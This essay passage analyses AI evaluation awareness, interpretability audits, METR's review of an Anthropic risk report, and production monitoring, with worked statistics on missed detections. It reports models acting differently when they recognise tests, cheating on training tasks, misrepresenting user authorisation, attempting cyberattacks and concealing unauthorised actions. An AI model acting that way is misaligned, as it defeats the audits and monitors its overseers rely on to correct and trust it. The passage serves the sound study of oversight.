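### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

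By 2026 Anthropic was also measuring how often a model recognised a test without saying so. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes this as one of the most innovative parts of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the same card, puts this unspoken awareness at about 29 per cent. Mythos Preview's written remarks about testing were about 30 per cent more common than those of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals in a new way.

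A feature can be active merely because the text is about its subject, so readings like these need care. Elsewhere in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports finding activity related to faking and concealment when the model answered questions about its own circumstances. The activity clustered around phrases such as "performing contentment" and might have reflected only the wording. A feature for fake content could likewise respond to an email about counterfeit handbags.

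The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but considered the trend worth watching closely.

Anthropic then released two pairs of models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, and another for version 5.1 followed in September. In each pair, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, which covers Mythos 5, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

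Version 5.2 followed in November. By then, Anthropic was using a scoring system that cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's recognition that it was being tested to a particular choice it made.

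| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 29 per cent for Mythos Preview doesn't belong in this table, because it counts unspoken awareness and not awareness connected to a choice.

As cheema complains, the card for version 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might refuse a request it would otherwise have accepted or, because nothing real seems to be at stake, accept one it would otherwise have refused.

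The missing estimate makes a large difference. Suppose Mythos 5.2 would misbehave in 2 per cent of all scenarios if it recognised none of them as tests, and recognition prevents misbehaviour completely. If the recognised 43 per cent are a random selection, the audit would find misbehaviour in 1.1 per cent of scenarios, more than half the rate without recognition. But the recognised scenarios may be the ones most likely to elicit misbehaviour. If the model would otherwise misbehave in 10 per cent of those and in none of the others, the audit would find no misbehaviour, while the rate without recognition would be 4.3 per cent. The published recognition rate is 43 per cent in both cases. Suppressing recognition in the same scenarios, with the controls from the Sonnet 4.5 work, would help distinguish the two cases.

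Even if a model never recognises when it is being tested, it can have faults too rare for an audit to find. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented what a user had authorised less than 0.01 per cent of the time. The audit for Mythos Preview consisted of about 2,300 investigations. If a fault occurred independently in one investigation in 10,000, an audit of that size would have only about a 20 per cent chance of finding it.

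### How inspection affected the releases

Inspection could lead a developer to change a model, add a safeguard or delay a release, or it could merely inform the report. For Sonnet 4.5, it informed the report and affected how much weight the other tests deserved. Anthropic described the model as very likely one of the most trustworthy yet released, partly because its behaviour under suppression was still at least comparable to that of older models. The company also concluded that it needed more realistic tests and recommended making this kind of inspection standard in pre-release testing.

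The clearest change in Anthropic's judgement during 2026 had another cause. In the card for version 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", saying that it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, in which models had behaved unexpectedly.

Bad behaviour also led to the clearest change in training. After noticing that the model sometimes cheated on computer tasks, Anthropic examined the environments used to train it on them. Around half either rewarded some form of cheating or left an opportunity for it. Anthropic temporarily removed these environments from future training runs. Nobody had noticed the loopholes before because earlier models couldn't find them.

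Reading internal activity did add a safeguard against dangerous requests from users, but not against misalignment. In Fable 5.1, probes check for signs that someone wants help with a cyberattack. If a probe flags a conversation, a larger classifier checks it, and an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, may take over. This fallback model also makes mistakes. In a test with malicious instructions planted in web pages, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against the fallback model.

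A developer can also restrict who may use a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing work such as biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This addresses misuse of the model's abilities, but it would offer much less protection if the model itself behaved differently after release, since both versions share the same underlying network.

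Outsiders cannot easily tell whether inspection has ever delayed a release, because a company may postpone a model for several reasons at once and has little incentive to publish the main one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk of version 5.2 was still low, but argued that the company's risk ratings ultimately rest on informal judgement, because it gathers a lot of data without clearly stating which results would have changed the rating.

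A developer could answer that criticism by writing down the decision rule before running the experiment. For example, it could commit to delaying a release if suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested more than doubled the rate of serious misbehaviour, and suppressing random features did not. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the developer had kept to it.

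### What OpenAI and Google publish

Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that someone reading Astra's reasoning is less likely to notice a problem. Anthropic has a similar concern about Mythos 5.2.

This measurement is useful because reading text takes little effort and doesn't require interpreting internal features. It also shows when that method is becoming less dependable. But it can't replace a suppression experiment, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

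The error rates described earlier for Google DeepMind's probes measure how well they detect users' cyberattack requests. A model whose probes score well could still behave differently in tests than in deployment. The company's researchers are also interested in test recognition, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4.5 as its motivating example.

These publications report different kinds of results, so a customer can't use them to rank the companies' models. A low miss rate for cyberattack requests, a decline in readable reasoning and a 43 per cent rate of test recognition have no common scale. To compare models, the companies would have to run the same tests with the same definition of test recognition. Even then, suppressing a feature at a given strength might affect one model much more than another.

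### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report. METR reviewed both the version of 11 February and a revised one that it received on 3 March.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes a longer argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. The report supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of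 how the models were trained, and alignment test results.

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

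METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. For the review, the reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report and did not run their own tests of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. METR says that it made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that the conclusions stayed the same.

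METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement, since an assurance based on a model's inability to do much harm unnoticed lasts only until a more capable model replaces it. Good evidence of alignment might carry over to the next model, at least in part, if Anthropic trained both in a similar way, but evidence of limited ability has to be collected again for each model. Anthropic judged that version 5.1 had better covert capabilities than its predecessors, but the improvement was not large enough to change Anthropic's conclusions.

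### What it means to find nothing

METR's doubt about the methods is one case of a more general argument by Neel Nanda, the first author of Google DeepMind's essay. He argues that inspection can demonstrate a problem, but that failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Researchers can test a suspicious feature by suppressing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. They cannot do this for features they haven't found, and the available tools miss some.

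Some invented numbers illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a serious hidden problem. An inspection finds such problems 15 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of sound models.

| Result | Chance of a problem, if inspection finds 15% | Chance of a problem, if inspection finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reported | 63% | 91% |
| Nothing found | 8.7% | 1.1% |

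With the weaker inspection, a reported problem raises the chance from 10 to 63 per cent, but finding nothing lowers it only to 8.7 per cent. A company unwilling to release the model at 10 per cent would have little reason to release it at 8.7 per cent.

The best reply, shown in the table's last column, is that finding nothing is weak evidence only if the inspection usually misses problems. Researchers can measure how often it does by planting hidden problems in models and counting how many of them auditors find, as Anthropic did with its natural language autoencoders. The success rate in that test was close to that of the weaker inspection in the table, but the test covered only one motivation in one small model, and later tools could do better.

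Combining methods helps too. If their failures were independent, three methods that each find half of all problems would together miss only one in eight. But their failures may well be correlated. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, every method that studies it during tests could miss the same problem.

This reply depends on planted problems being about as hard to find as natural ones. A problem that researchers create with a few weeks of extra training might leave clearer traces than one that develops over all of a model's training. The detection rate measured on planted problems would then be too high for natural ones, which is itself an example of distribution shift. Some planted problems have been hard to find by other means. When Anthropic trained a version of its Opus model that exploited flaws in its tasks, the model still passed the automated alignment tests,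 with a slightly better overall score than before.

Nanda's argument is therefore right about current methods, but I would not extend it to every future one. A developer that reports finding no problems should also report how often the same inspection found deliberately planted problems, and what kinds of problems those were. Without that figure, readers can't tell which column of the table applies.

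### Monitoring the model in use

One way around a model's ability to recognise tests is to look for problems in real use. In the Anthropic interpretability team's December 2026 statement of priorities, Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and that tools that do this are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

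These tools can also help investigate what influenced a model's decision after something has gone wrong. For example, Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. In such cases, investigators already know which conversation to examine and what happened in it, so they can spend hours on a few transcripts and test each explanation by changing the model's activity.

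Monitoring is harder, because it means finding those conversations among a vast number of ordinary ones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations, it catches 80 cases, misses 20 and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the company stopped the model at every alarm, it would interrupt about 10,000 ordinary conversations.

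The same monitor is more useful as a first filter. A second check that keeps 90 per cent of the real alarms and removes 99 per cent of the false ones would leave 72 real alarms and about 100 false ones, few enough for people to read. But the second check can't recover the 20 cases the first monitor missed, and it would miss 8 more. For irreversible actions, such as deleting a company's records, a developer still needs a safeguard that works without an alarm, such as withholding permission to delete them.
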